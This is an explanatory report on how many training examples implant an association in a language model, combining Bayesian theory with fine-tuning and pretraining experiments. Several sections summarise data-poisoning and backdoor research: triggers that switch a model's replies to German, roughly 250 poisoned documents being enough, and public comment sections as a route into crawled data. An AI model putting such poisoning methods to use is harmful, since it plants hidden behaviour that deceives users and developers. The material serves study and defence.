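# How many training examples it takes to implant an association in a language model

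## What it means to implant an association and how examples are counted

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. It learns nearly everything it can do from example texts, including associations, which are links from a subject or cue to an attribute or behaviour. For example, a model that completes "Paris is in" with "Europe" has an association between Paris and Europe. Implanting an association means adding training examples that create a link the model did not have before. Some experiments have needed about 20 examples and others about 1,000, but part of this difference arises because researchers count different things.

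A language model can learn a new association during either pretraining or fine-tuning. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, while the training software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning continues this process on a much smaller set of texts chosen for a purpose, such as teaching the model to answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words and word fragments) and fine-tuned others on 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

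Researchers commonly split a fact into a subject, a relation and an answer. In "Paris is in Europe", the subject is Paris, the relation links a place to its continent, and the answer is Europe. Other associations link a cue to a behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to reply in German when a prompt begins with the user name Michael. The name is a trigger, a feature of the input that produces the planted behaviour. A planted behaviour that appears only when its trigger is present is called a backdoor.

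A planted example is a training example that carries the association under study. Security papers call this a poisoned example. Every other training example is a clean example, even if it contains many mistakes.

### From repeating a sentence to answering about new subjects

A fictional railway company paints its station doors green in France and orange in Italy. A model trains on sentences such as "The station door in Lyon is green" and "The station door in Turin is orange". No sentence names a country or gives the rule. Whether the model counts as having learned the association depends on how much the test differs from those sentences.

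The least demanding test is whether the model can repeat what it was trained on, for example by continuing "The station door in Lyon is" with "green". It could pass by storing a string of words, so *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) separates memorisation, which stays tied to particular training texts, from knowledge, which a model can apply in other contexts. Remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" counts as memorisation.

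A stricter test is whether the model answers "green" to a reworded question, such as what colour a traveller sees on the entrance to Lyon's station. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about fictional people and places into the pretraining of OLMo, an open model, and tracked the probability it gave to the right words. That probability rose most for the exact training sentence, less for a paraphrase, and least for statements that combined several sentences of the passage. When each repetition of a passage was worded differently, the gap between the exact sentence and the paraphrase almost disappeared.

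*User as Engram* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a much smaller test. It used local parameter edits to write four facts into a model, with one phrasing per fact. The model then answered 10 of 20 reworded questions correctly, mostly those that ended in the same words as the original. Writing each fact in all five test phrasings raised the score to 100%, but the test then contained no phrasing new to the model. *FictionalQA* (2025) found that the conditions that favour word-for-word memorisation may differ from those that favour learning the fact. Training on compact lists of facts improved question answering least, and training on more varied documents improved it more. The number of examples a model needs to repeat a fact word for word is therefore a poor guide to the number it needs to answer reworded questions.

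Another test is whether the model can use the fact in other tasks. A model trained on the fact that the station door in Lyon is green might be asked what color paint a painter needs to touch up that door, or which city has a green station door. Models often fail such tests. *The Future of Facts* (2026), summarizing earlier work, reports that fine-tuning on "A is B" does not teach "B is A", and that models handle such reversals and simple syllogisms considerably better when the facts are in the prompt than when they are learned through fine-tuning.

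The most important test of how associations spread uses Toulouse as an unseen subject, meaning one that is absent from the training examples that carry the association and is used to test whether the link generalises. The model already knows of Toulouse, and to answer "green" it has to use what it learned earlier, that Toulouse and Lyon are both in France. The planted sentences also need at least two colours. If green were the only colour, a model that answered green for Toulouse might have learned only that station doors are green, and it would give the same answer for Genoa.

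In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) gave each continent an arbitrary animal. They trained models on pairs such as Paris and "crab", without mentioning continents, and then asked about places they had left out, such as Munich. They call the result statistical generalisation and distinguish it from paraphrase, where only the wording changes, and from entailment, where the new fact must be true if the old ones are. In their example, a woman named Mary grew up in France, went to French schools and writes books in French, so she is very probably, but not certainly, a native speaker of French. The railway example is also uncertain, because the company could have made an exception for Toulouse.

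A careful study scores trained and unseen subjects separately, because a low score on unseen subjects can mean either that the association did not generalize or that the model never learned it. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) used separate pools of names for the training sequences and the main test. In one run, the model's final accuracy was 1.000 on names from training and 0.903 on new names. Without any planted sequences, accuracy on new names was only 0.283. The model had therefore learned the task, and its lower accuracy on new names came from not fully generalizing.

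These outcomes are only roughly ordered by difficulty. A model could answer "green" for Toulouse and still fail to answer "Lyon" when asked for a city with a green door.

### Four figures for one dataset

Suppose the planted sentences cover ten French and ten Italian cities, with five differently worded sentences for each city. The training set also contains 9,900 clean texts, and training makes three passes (epochs) over the whole set.

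| What an author might report | Calculation | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct subjects | 10 + 10 cities | 20 |
| Distinct texts | 20 cities × 5 wordings | 100 |
| Total exposures | 100 texts × 3 passes | 300 |
| Share of the data | 100 of 10,000 texts | 1% |

An author could truthfully write that the association took 20, 100 or 300 examples, or 1% of the data. The two terms that recur most are count, the number of planted examples (here 100), and share, the fraction of all training examples that are planted. Adding another 10,000 clean texts would halve the share but leave the other three figures unchanged.

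Counts from real experiments need to be broken down in the same way. Mehri and Schütze required at least 25 training subjects per relation and at least four per answer, used four wordings for each subject, and made 20 passes. Their smallest permitted relation therefore had 25 subjects, 100 texts and 2,000 exposures. Each fact appeared 80 times, and the facts made up 100% of the training set. None of these figures is the minimum needed to implant an association, since Mehri and Schütze describe 20 passes as conservatively many. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) fine-tuned models on 160 sentences, which combined ten sentence patterns, four subject nouns and four object nouns with the invented verb "blorked". The set can accurately be described as either "160 examples" or "one new word in ten patterns".

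The quantities also differ in their effects. Chang and colleagues showed OLMo some passages ten times in identical form and others ten times in changing paraphrases, which varied the number of distinct texts while keeping the number of exposures the same. Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain but faster forgetting, and after 2,000 training steps the two groups were at a similar level. To separate the effects of such factors, an experiment has to vary them one at a time. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026) did this with BabyBERTa, a small model, varying the number of training sentences, the proportion that broke the rule, and the number of passes (four or ten). It averaged results across three models per condition and tested them on new sentences.

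The planted share also depends on the unit used to measure it. If planted sentences in the railway dataset average 20 tokens and clean texts average 200, the planted material is 1% of the texts but about 0.1% of the tokens. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, use both units. They count whole web pages when they estimate how much outside text could reach a training set, even though the inserted passages averaged only 37.5 words. For their training runs, they give the planted share as a percentage of tokens, from 0.001% to 0.1%.

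Neither the count nor the share of planted examples is enough on its own. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The same count thus gave shares that differed by a factor of more than 20. *Homeopathic Learning* fixed the training set at 30,000 examples. German replies peaked at 58.7% when 9,000 of the examples (30%) were planted and fell to zero when all of them were, so the count alone would have been misleading.

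### Learning curves and threshold counts

A learning curve plots performance against the number of examples or training steps, where a step is one update of the parameters. The same runs can look different depending on the choice of axis. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study by Souly and colleagues, plotted the same runs against both the percentage of training completed and the number of planted documents processed so far. Models trained on 500 planted documents in total began to change roughly a fifth to a quarter of the way through training, while those trained on 250 began to change about halfway through or later. When plotted against the number of planted documents processed, the curves were close together, especially for the larger models.

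Accuracy also does not always rise steadily during training. In the *Copying Before Suppression* run that ended at 0.903 on new names, accuracy had dropped to 0.457 at step 2,000, so anyone who stopped there would have reported a failure.

A threshold count is the smallest number of planted examples at which a model reaches a stated success rate in a given setup. Suppose the model in the railway experiment answers correctly on unseen cities 30% of the time with 50 planted texts, 60% with 100, 85% with 200 and 95% with 400. Among the counts tried, the threshold is 100 for a 50% success rate, 200 for 80% and 400 for 90%.

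Published studies require different success rates before they count an association as implanted. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that operate software tools, requires at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 planted examples reached that rate, and success became common from about 1,000. Near the boundary, the outcome depended on the random seed, the number that sets the chance elements of a training run, so the threshold is a range even when the required success rate is fixed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger, success passed 80% at somewhere between 50 and 90 planted examples. They also varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, and the number of examples needed to pass 80% ranged from 20 at the highest rate to 90 at the lowest. The figures of 90 and 750 are not directly comparable,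 because the models, behaviours and required success rates all differ.

Researchers also have to choose how to measure success. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) scores the same runs by Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and by Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts does. If each attempt succeeds independently 5% of the time, Pass@1 is 5% and Pass@32 is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. With a threshold of 80%, the same model would fail on Pass@1 and succeed on Pass@32. Backdoor tests also need prompts without the trigger. If the trigger is meant to make a model answer in German, a model that always answers in German would pass a test that used only prompts with the trigger. Souly and colleagues therefore measure how often the model behaves normally without the trigger, and how often it ignores a phrase that resembles the trigger.

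The spacing of the experiments also limits how precisely the threshold is known. In their main pretraining runs, Souly and colleagues tried 100, 250 and 500 documents. They found that 100 were not enough and that about 250 can be, so the threshold lies somewhere between those two numbers.

### Why the number matters

Most pretraining text comes from the public web, and Anthropic points out that anyone can publish a page that ends up in it. If an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data, large training sets would offer some protection. Earlier work assumed a share of 0.1%, which is 260 million tokens for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained. If a fixed number of examples is enough, the attacker needs no more planted text for a larger training set and has more places to insert it.

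The number of examples needed is a separate question from how much of the training data outsiders can reach. Graf and colleagues estimate that text posted in public comment sections could end up in about 0.13% of crawled documents after the usual filtering, compared with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. They simulated the posting on stored copies of web pages, so the figure estimates potential exposure rather than actual attacks. Outside contractors can also supply fine-tuning data, but Souly and colleagues note that the feasibility of attacking by that route has been studied less.

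Associations also form with no attacker involved. The inference that makes Mary a French speaker is useful, and models would be much less capable without it. The same inference produces a stereotype when the training texts happen to attach a trait to some members of a group and the model extends it to members the texts never mention. An error that several websites copy from one another works like a small batch of planted examples. If the threshold count is low, a handful of such pages could matter even in a very large training set. Nobody has labelled these pages, so researchers have to find and count them after the model has been trained.

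## What Bayesian theory predicts about the number of examples

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis given new evidence. One can calculate how many examples a learner that followed the rule exactly would need to learn a new association. The number depends on how implausible the association was beforehand and how much better it predicts each example than the alternative does. This gives a useful baseline for the counts that researchers measure in language models.

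### From prior odds to a number of examples

In the earlier railway company example, the learner compares two hypotheses. The green hypothesis is that every station in France has a green door, and the rival hypothesis is that each station manager picks the door's colour at random from ten. Before reading anything about doors, the learner puts the odds at a million to one against the green hypothesis.

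The learner then reads that the door in Lyon is green. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the green hypothesis G after a sentence x as P(G | x) = P(x | G) × P(G) / P(x), and the same expression holds for the rival hypothesis R. Dividing one by the other removes P(x):

P(G | x) / P(R | x) = [P(G) / P(R)] × [P(x | G) / P(x | R)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the first bracket is the prior odds, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio, r. A green door in Lyon is certain under G and has a probability of one in ten under R, so r is 10. If the next sentence is independent of this one and has the same r, it multiplies the odds by 10 again. After n such sentences:

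posterior odds = prior odds × rⁿ

The two hypotheses are equally probable when rⁿ equals the odds against G. Taking logarithms gives the number of examples:

n = ln(odds against) / ln(r)

For odds of a million to one and r = 10, the learner needs 13.8 / 2.3, or 6, examples to reach even odds. If the managers had only two colours to choose from, r would be 2 and the learner would need about 20. Reaching 99% confidence takes a few more.

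| Odds against the association | r | Examples to reach even odds | Examples to reach 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 2 | 20 | 27 |
| 100 to 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 to 1 | 2 | 7 | 14 |

The number of examples needed is much more sensitive to weak evidence than to low prior odds. Making the association 10,000 times less plausible, from odds of 100 to 1 against to a million to 1 against, only triples the number. At a million to 1, lowering r from 2 to 1.1 raises it from 20 to 145, and lowering r to 1.01 raises it to almost 1,400.

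The formula also implies a sudden change in probability. With prior odds of a million to one against the green hypothesis and r = 10, its probability is 1% after four examples, 9% after five, 50% after six, 91% after seven and 99% after eight. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) found similar S-shaped curves with up to 128 examples in a model's prompt, where the model's parameters do not change. The paper modelled the log posterior odds as the log prior odds plus the log likelihood ratio, and its predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. That fit, however, required evidence to grow more slowly than the number of examples, so later examples counted for less than earlier ones.

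### Worden's rule of six

*A Theory of Language Learning* (Worden, 2021) uses the same reasoning to estimate how many times a child must hear a word to learn its meaning. Worden wrote the paper in 1996 and posted it with a new preface in 2021. In his account, a rule links a condition, such as hearing the word "cat", to an effect, such as a cat being present. He measures both in bits, and each extra bit halves the probability that a scene matches by chance.

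Longer rules start with lower prior odds. Worden sets the prior probability of a rule roughly at 2 to the power −λ times its length in bits, where λ controls how heavily length counts against a rule. But a rule with a detailed effect also makes a more striking prediction, so each success is stronger evidence. The number of positive examples needed is then

L = λ × (bits in condition + bits in effect) / (bits in effect)

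Suppose the condition and the effect are 10 bits each and λ is 3. The odds against the rule are 2⁶⁰ to 1, about a billion billion to one, and each positive example has an r of 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The number of positive examples needed is 60 / 10 = 6. Doubling the length of both parts gives 120 / 20, which is still 6. Worden therefore suggests six positive examples as a rule of thumb, but says the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 10, because it depends heavily on λ and real prior probabilities are more complicated than his formula. The 6 in the table above comes from very different odds, so the match is a coincidence.

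Worden's more surprising result is that the number of positive examples needed stays about the same however many negative ones come in between. In a negative example, the condition holds but the effect does not follow, as when a child hears "cat" with no cat in sight. Worden's rules only have to work some of the time, and the learner estimates how often from the data, so a failure lowers that estimate without refuting the rule. Worden suggests that the result holds even for rules that work only 5% of the time.

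The independence is only approximate. At a success rate of 5%, his full expression gives about 14 positive examples for the rule with 10 bits in each part, and about 8 for the rule with 20. The independence fails completely when the effect is no more common after the condition than by chance, because there is then no association to learn.

Most clean examples in a language model's training data are not negative examples in this sense. A recipe or a football report is unrelated to station doors, so it is equally probable whether or not doors in France are green. Its r is therefore 1, and any number of such texts leaves the odds unchanged. A page that describes a blue door in Marseille is a negative example because it contradicts the association.

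Learning an exception to a known rule can take far more than six examples. Vervet monkeys, for instance, learn to ignore one individual whose alarm calls are usually false. One false alarm is weak evidence that this monkey is unreliable, since other monkeys also make mistakes. Worden calculates that a typical exception of this kind would need more than 60 examples under his simple prior. If the learner already expects rules to have exceptions, the number falls to between 5 and 10.

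Worden did not intend his theory to describe neural networks, which include language models. He contrasted the fast learning it describes with networks that needed thousands of examples, and wrote in the 2021 preface that neural networks still could not learn quickly in complex domains. The figure of six examples is therefore a benchmark for an ideal learner, not a prediction for language models.

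### How the spread of examples limits an association

If every example of a French station with green doors is from Provence, a learner who accepts the association still has to decide whether it covers all of France or only Provence. The psychologists Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths addressed this problem in 2001 with the size principle, which favours the smallest category that contains all the examples.

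If the examples are random draws from a category with k members, each one has a probability of 1/k, and a set of n examples has a probability of (1/k)ⁿ. Suppose the learner knows 200 French cities with stations, 20 of them in Provence, and starts with two equally plausible rules, one covering only Provence and the other all of France. A sentence about Marseille has a probability of 1/20 under the Provence rule and 1/200 under the France rule, a likelihood ratio of 10. After three sentences about Provençal cities, the Provence rule is 1,000 times as probable as the France rule. The probability that the correct rule extends to Toulouse, which is not in Provence, falls from 9% after one example to 0.1% after three.

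More examples can therefore make a learner generalise less. A single green door in Lille would reverse this by ruling out the Provence rule. Prior odds also matter. If the learner had initially thought a national colour scheme 1,000 times more plausible than a regional one, the three Provençal cities would only have made the two equally likely.

All this assumes that the examples are random draws from the category. If someone wrote about stations in Provence only because they live there, the clustering is not evidence for either hypothesis. Web text is also not a random sample, since famous cities appear in it far more often than small ones.

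Language models do not always follow the size principle, at least when the examples are in the prompt. In *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025) gave five older models prompts saying that a computer program had produced certain numbers or cities, and asked whether it would also produce another. Given 2, 16 and 4, an ideal learner strongly prefers powers of two to even numbers, because only 7 numbers up to 100 are powers of two, while 50 are even. The models did not show this strong preference, and missing information about the items did not explain why. When the prompt also listed each item's properties, the models began to favour the smaller category, and GPT-4o matched human answers almost perfectly on the number task. The models apparently had the relevant information but did not compare the possible categories unless the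 prompt listed them. Training may work differently because it changes the model's parameters.

### Predictions for language models

The odds formula implies that an association should take fewer examples when the model's prior knowledge makes it more plausible. At r = 2, an association with prior odds of a million to one against it would take 20 examples, and one with odds of a hundred to one against it would take 7. Experiments with prompts give this some support. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced paths through a hidden grid or ring. The ring takes 64 bits to describe and the grid 96. Their fitted formula gave the ring higher prior odds, and the model needed less text to pick it up.

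Clean data should matter little unless it contradicts the association. A number of planted examples that works in a small training set should also work in a much larger one. The near-constant count that Souly and colleagues found fits this prediction, but their 250 documents are about forty times Worden's six. (The loss of quality on clean text is a separate outcome, which Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, model mathematically.)

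The size principle also predicts that varied subjects will widen generalisation. Ten planted sentences about cities all over France should lead a model to answer "green" for Toulouse more often than ten about cities in Provence. If the model follows the principle closely, adding Provençal cities should make it less likely to answer "green" for Toulouse.

### Where the theory may fail

Language models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts their parameters without listing hypotheses or multiplying odds. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) accepts that a trained model can closely approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but points out that this does not make the training itself Bayesian updating.

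Unlike an exact Bayesian learner, a language model is trained with a learning rate. Souly and colleagues found that changing it changed the number of examples needed, even though the texts carried the same kind of evidence.

Even so, a modified version of the formula can describe some training runs very well. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on artificial tasks such as predicting draws from urns of coloured balls. A network could either memorise the urns it had seen in training or learn a general method that also worked on new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled the odds of memorising against generalising after N training steps as

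log odds = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK^β

Here ΔL is the advantage of memorising in prediction error, and ΔK^β is a penalty for its greater complexity, which plays the part of the prior odds. The values of α, β and γ come from fitting the formula to the networks' predictions. With only these three adjustable numbers, it accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on one of the three tasks, and did about as well on the others. The odds are even at

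N* = [ΔK^β / (γΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

This formula differs from the earlier one, prior odds divided by evidence per step, only in its exponent. When α is 0, the exponent is 1 and evidence accumulates at a constant rate, as in exact Bayesian updating. When α is one half, evidence grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so 6 steps become 36 and 20 become 400, other things being equal. An α of two thirds would turn Worden's 6 into 216, close to the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues, but an adjustable exponent can match any single number.

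The urn experiments also support the prediction about varied subjects. Networks trained on more urns used the general method for longer before switching to memorising, and the delay grew faster than the number of urns. But these were small networks with two main strategies available, and a language model trained on web text has many more.

Another problem is that the formula treats every example as independent evidence. Once a learner has read that the door in Lyon is green, a second copy of the sentence is likely under either hypothesis, so its r is close to 1. The railway dataset has 20 cities, 100 texts and 300 exposures, and the n in the formula is therefore closest to the number of cities. An error that ten websites copied from one another should also count about once. But gradient descent changes the parameters again for every copy, and a model may need that repetition to store the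 fact. Kowalyshyn and colleagues allow for related examples in prompts with an exponent like the one above, but they estimate it from the model's behaviour rather than from the texts.

The value of r is also unknown for real text. It was easy to calculate for the railway because the rival hypothesis specified ten equally likely colours. Calculating it for a real web page would require knowing how probable the page's exact wording was if the association were true and if it were false, allowing for jokes, mistakes and copying. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures something similar for prompts by tracking how far each new piece of evidence shifts a model's log odds, but training on the same text may have a different effect.

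A single threshold count cannot refute the formula without an independent estimate of r, because some value of r will fit any count. If the odds against an association are a million to one, a threshold of 6 examples implies an r of 10, and a threshold of 250 implies an r of about 1.06. Comparing associations is a better test, because r cancels out if the planted texts are equally informative. An association with odds of a hundred to one against it should then need a third as many examples as one with odds of a million to one against it.

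## Fine-tuning experiments that test subjects left out of training

The Bayesian calculation assumes that the learner can group Lyon with Toulouse. A language model may correctly answer that both cities are in France and still fail to group them when it learns something new about one of them. Researchers can check for this by fine-tuning a model on some members of a group and testing it on the others.

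### Continents relabelled as animals

Mehri and Schütze tested left-out subjects in the animal experiment described earlier, which assigned "crab" to Europe and "zebra" to Asia. They trained models on places such as Paris, then had them label others such as Munich. The training sentences described emblems in an invented novel, so "crab" was a fact about the story rather than a false claim about Italy. The test questions used wording that did not appear in training.

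The choice of animals was random, so nothing in the pretraining text links Munich to crabs. A model can get Munich right only by using information it already has about Munich and Paris. The test is fairly lenient because it compares only the labels that belong to the relation, so a model choosing among five animals would be right 20% of the time by guessing. The score averages over the answers, so a continent with many places doesn't dominate it.

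The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 open-weight models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Some relations linked companies to their headquarters cities. Six others linked each of the same 300 towns to its region, its country's language, or a band of latitude, longitude, elevation or population. Every relation had at least five answers, and every answer had at least four subjects for training and one for testing.

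All 11 models reached 100% accuracy on the training subjects of every relation, but they made 37,571 errors on unseen subjects, spread over 757 of the 770 combinations of model and relation. In those 757 cases, the model had learned the training pairs without fully learning the rule behind them.

The models probably had enough evidence to learn the rule. The smallest relation allowed in the experiment had 25 training subjects and five answers. The first subject for each answer only shows which animal goes with which continent. Each of the other 20 examples is five times as probable if the animals follow the continents as it is if they are random, so together they favour the rule by a factor of 5²⁰, or nearly 100 trillion. An ideal learner that considered grouping by continent would be almost certain of the rule long before the last subject. The models' failures therefore depend more on which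 groupings they can use than on how many examples they saw.

### What a linear probe measures

Mehri and Schütze proposed that a grouping is usable if it has a simple layout in a model's internal representation. When a model processes the word "Paris", each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and later layers compute the next word from these lists. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point. If the points for European places lie on one side of a straight line and those for Asian places on the other, a very simple classifier can tell them apart. If the European points form a ring around the Asian ones, their positions still distinguish the two groups, but no straight line separates them.

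A linear probe is a classifier that can draw only straight boundaries. It gives each possible answer a score by multiplying every coordinate by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant:

score for answer a = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆z₁₆ + b

The probe predicts the answer with the highest score. Each answer has its own weights and constant. The researchers fit these to subjects whose answers they know and leave the model itself unchanged.

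The formula has 16 coordinates because Mehri and Schütze first compressed each list to the 16 directions along which the subjects varied most. They also rescaled the directions so that each counted equally. Without the compression, a probe with thousands of weights could fit 25 subjects perfectly by chance.

The coordinates come from the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning, at the last token of the subject's name. These models process text from left to right, so in the prompt "Paris is located in", the model has processed only "Paris" at that point. The probe therefore measures the information available from the name alone.

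To score the probe, the researchers split the training subjects into ten parts and tested the probe on each part after fitting it on the other nine. For each test part, they chose the layer using only the other nine. Linear readability is the resulting accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most frequent answer. None of these steps used the subjects reserved for the final test of the fine-tuned model.

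### Linear readability compared with recall

Generalisation might instead depend on how accurately the pretrained model already answers for a relation. Mehri and Schütze therefore also measured recall, the share of subjects for which the pretrained model gave the correct original answer, such as "Europe" for Paris. For each model, they then calculated the correlation between each measure and accuracy on unseen subjects across the 70 relations. A correlation of 1 means the points fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means there is no linear trend.

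| Predictor of accuracy on unseen subjects | Held constant | Correlation, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | nothing | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability | recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability | number of answers | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| Linear readability | number of training subjects | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Linear readability | how often pretraining text mentions the subjects | 0.85 to 0.91 |
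| Linear readability | all four | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | nothing | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall | linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

A straight line based on linear readability accounts for 76% to 85% of the variation (the squared correlation), compared with 40% to 55% for one based on recall. Much of recall's share comes from its overlap with linear readability, because relations that a model recalls well tend to be linearly readable too.

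To hold the other property constant, the researchers used it to predict both linear readability and accuracy, then correlated what those predictions left unexplained. Controlling for the number of answers is important because a relation with 80 answers is harder than one with five for both the probe and the fine-tuned model, so the two scores would be correlated even if they had nothing else in common. The number of training subjects matters for a similar reason, since the probe and the model learn from the same subjects and should both do better with more of them.

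The result also held when arbitrary parts of the design were changed. On the smallest model, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 when the labels came from any of 13 other noun categories instead of animals. Three runs with different random labels and seeds gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

Mehri and Schütze call a fact active if a model can build new knowledge on it in this way, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it. This distinction helps with a problem the Bayesian formula left open. The 70 relations differ in whether the model has the grouping in a form it can easily use. They cannot differ much in how plausible the new facts were, because all of them used equally arbitrary labels.

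The evidence is still correlational, because nobody varied how linearly readable a single set of facts was and measured whether generalisation changed. A plausible mechanism is that if European places already lie on one side of a straight boundary, associating "crab" with that side should take only a small change to the parameters.

### What the wrong answers reveal

The errors allow a closer test of that mechanism because the random labels make them traceable. If the fine-tuned model answers "zebra" for Munich, it has in effect placed Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated every wrong animal back this way and looked for a source that would have given the same wrong answer.

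The researchers considered the probe's three highest-ranked answers, the pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers, and several simpler explanations, such as always choosing the most frequent answer. When several explanations matched an error, the researchers divided the credit equally among them. To see how many matches would occur by chance, they shuffled each model's wrong answers among its errors and repeated the count.

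The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% after shuffling. The pretrained model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3%. So when a model wrongly put a town in Asia, for example, the probe predicted the mistake better than the pretrained model's answer when asked for the continent. This result is harder to explain away than the main correlation because it concerns individual subjects rather than whole relations. But the probe and the pretrained model together account for only a third of the errors.

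### The number of subjects was a control and not a variable

The study does not measure how many training subjects an association needs. The number of subjects varied between relations, and Mehri and Schütze corrected for that, but they did not train the same relation on increasing numbers of subjects per answer, such as 4, 8, 16 and 32, and compare the results.

The correction shows that linear readability predicts generalisation among relations with similar numbers of subjects, but not how much a given relation would gain from more subjects. No run had fewer than four subjects per answer, so three, two or even one might sometimes be enough.

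Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, worked close to the same minimum. Their training data gave every fictitious person a city but only some a language. For example, a model might learn that Alice lives in Paris, that Alice speaks French and that Raul lives in Paris. They then tested whether the model ranked "French" first as Raul's language. With five pairs of city and language, the models could learn the link from as few as four people per pair, or 20 in all.

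Raul's city appears in training, so he is an unseen subject only for the second half of the association. This makes the task easier than the animal experiment in one way, because the model does not need to know anything about Raul beforehand.

The five models did almost perfectly when the language was the real one for the city. Huang and colleagues ranked ten candidate answers by probability, starting from 0 for the most probable, and the correct language had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13. They also tried links with no basis in fact, such as between a person's country and the programming language they use. For these, the correct answer had an average rank between 0.15 and 4.55, depending on the model and the link.

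Huang and colleagues conclude that the models learned both real and fictitious links from very few subjects, but the models' success was uneven. A model that had learned only that the answer must be one of the five programming languages would average 2 by guessing among them. The average was better than that in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and fictitious link, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen-2-7B scored 4.55 when the cities had the wrong languages, which is no better than ordering all ten candidates at random.

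The same paper offers a mathematical account of why so few subjects can be enough. It analyses a single-layer transformer that applies two matrices in succession to turn the input into an answer. If the two are multiplied into one matrix before training, the network can still express the task, but it did not generalise when trained. The difference arises because gradient descent on two separate matrices favours solutions with a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is low when a matrix reuses a few patterns for many inputs. Storing "Paris goes with French" once gives a smaller nuclear norm than storing a language for each person separately.

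In this simplified network, the conditions for generalisation depend only on the proportion of people for whom training gave both the city and the language, not on their absolute number. The Bayesian prediction differs because someone with a known city and no stated language provides no evidence for or against the link. Experiments that vary the proportion would be needed to test whether it matters as much in a full-sized model.

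### Ten planted examples and four categories

The experiments so far test whether a model extends an association to new inputs. The output in a planted association can also be a category. For example, a model might learn to mention a year in every poem it writes. An experiment can then test whether it mentions years that did not appear in the planted poems.

Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *PoisonForge* on 12 open-weight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They added ten planted examples to 1,000 clean ones. In the runs relevant here, each planted example paired a poem-writing task with a response that mentioned something from one category five times. The categories were the years from 1970 to 2025, species of birds, countries in Central America and male pop singers. After fine-tuning, the researchers gave each model 500 new poem titles and searched its responses for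 items on a fixed list.

| Category | Items on the list | Different items in planted texts | Different items in outputs | Of these, new | Outputs with a listed item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 56 | 7 | 39 | 32 | 77.9% |
| Birds | 22 | 3 | 12 | 9 | 51.4% |
| Countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 59.4% |
| Singers | 86 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 12.7% |

The figures are averages over the 12 models. Years generalised most clearly. The models were trained on seven and also produced most of the others, including 2003, 2008 and 2013. For singers, the outputs mostly repeated two names from the planted texts, and many models produced no new name.

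Sun and colleagues report novelty as the share of distinct items in the outputs that were new, which was 82% for years, 75% for birds, 52% for countries and 53% for singers. This measure hides a large difference between countries and singers. It gives equal weight to a singer who appears once and one who appears in every other poem. It also lowers the figure for countries, because only five of the seven could be new. A fairer measure is the share of unplanted items that each model went on to use, which was 65% for years, 60% for countries, 47% for birds and about 5% for singers. By this measure, countries generalise nearly as well as years, and singers generalise far less than the other three categories.

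### Why singers differ from years

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference to the categories. They argue that years form a small, regular set, while people's names are too varied for a model to infer a rule from so few of them. This may well be right, but the experiment also varied other things.

One possible explanation is the number of different items in the planted texts, which contained seven years but only two or three items from each of the other categories. Seven years are better evidence for "any year" than three singers are for "any male pop singer". This cannot be the whole explanation, because three birds and two countries were enough for considerable generalisation.

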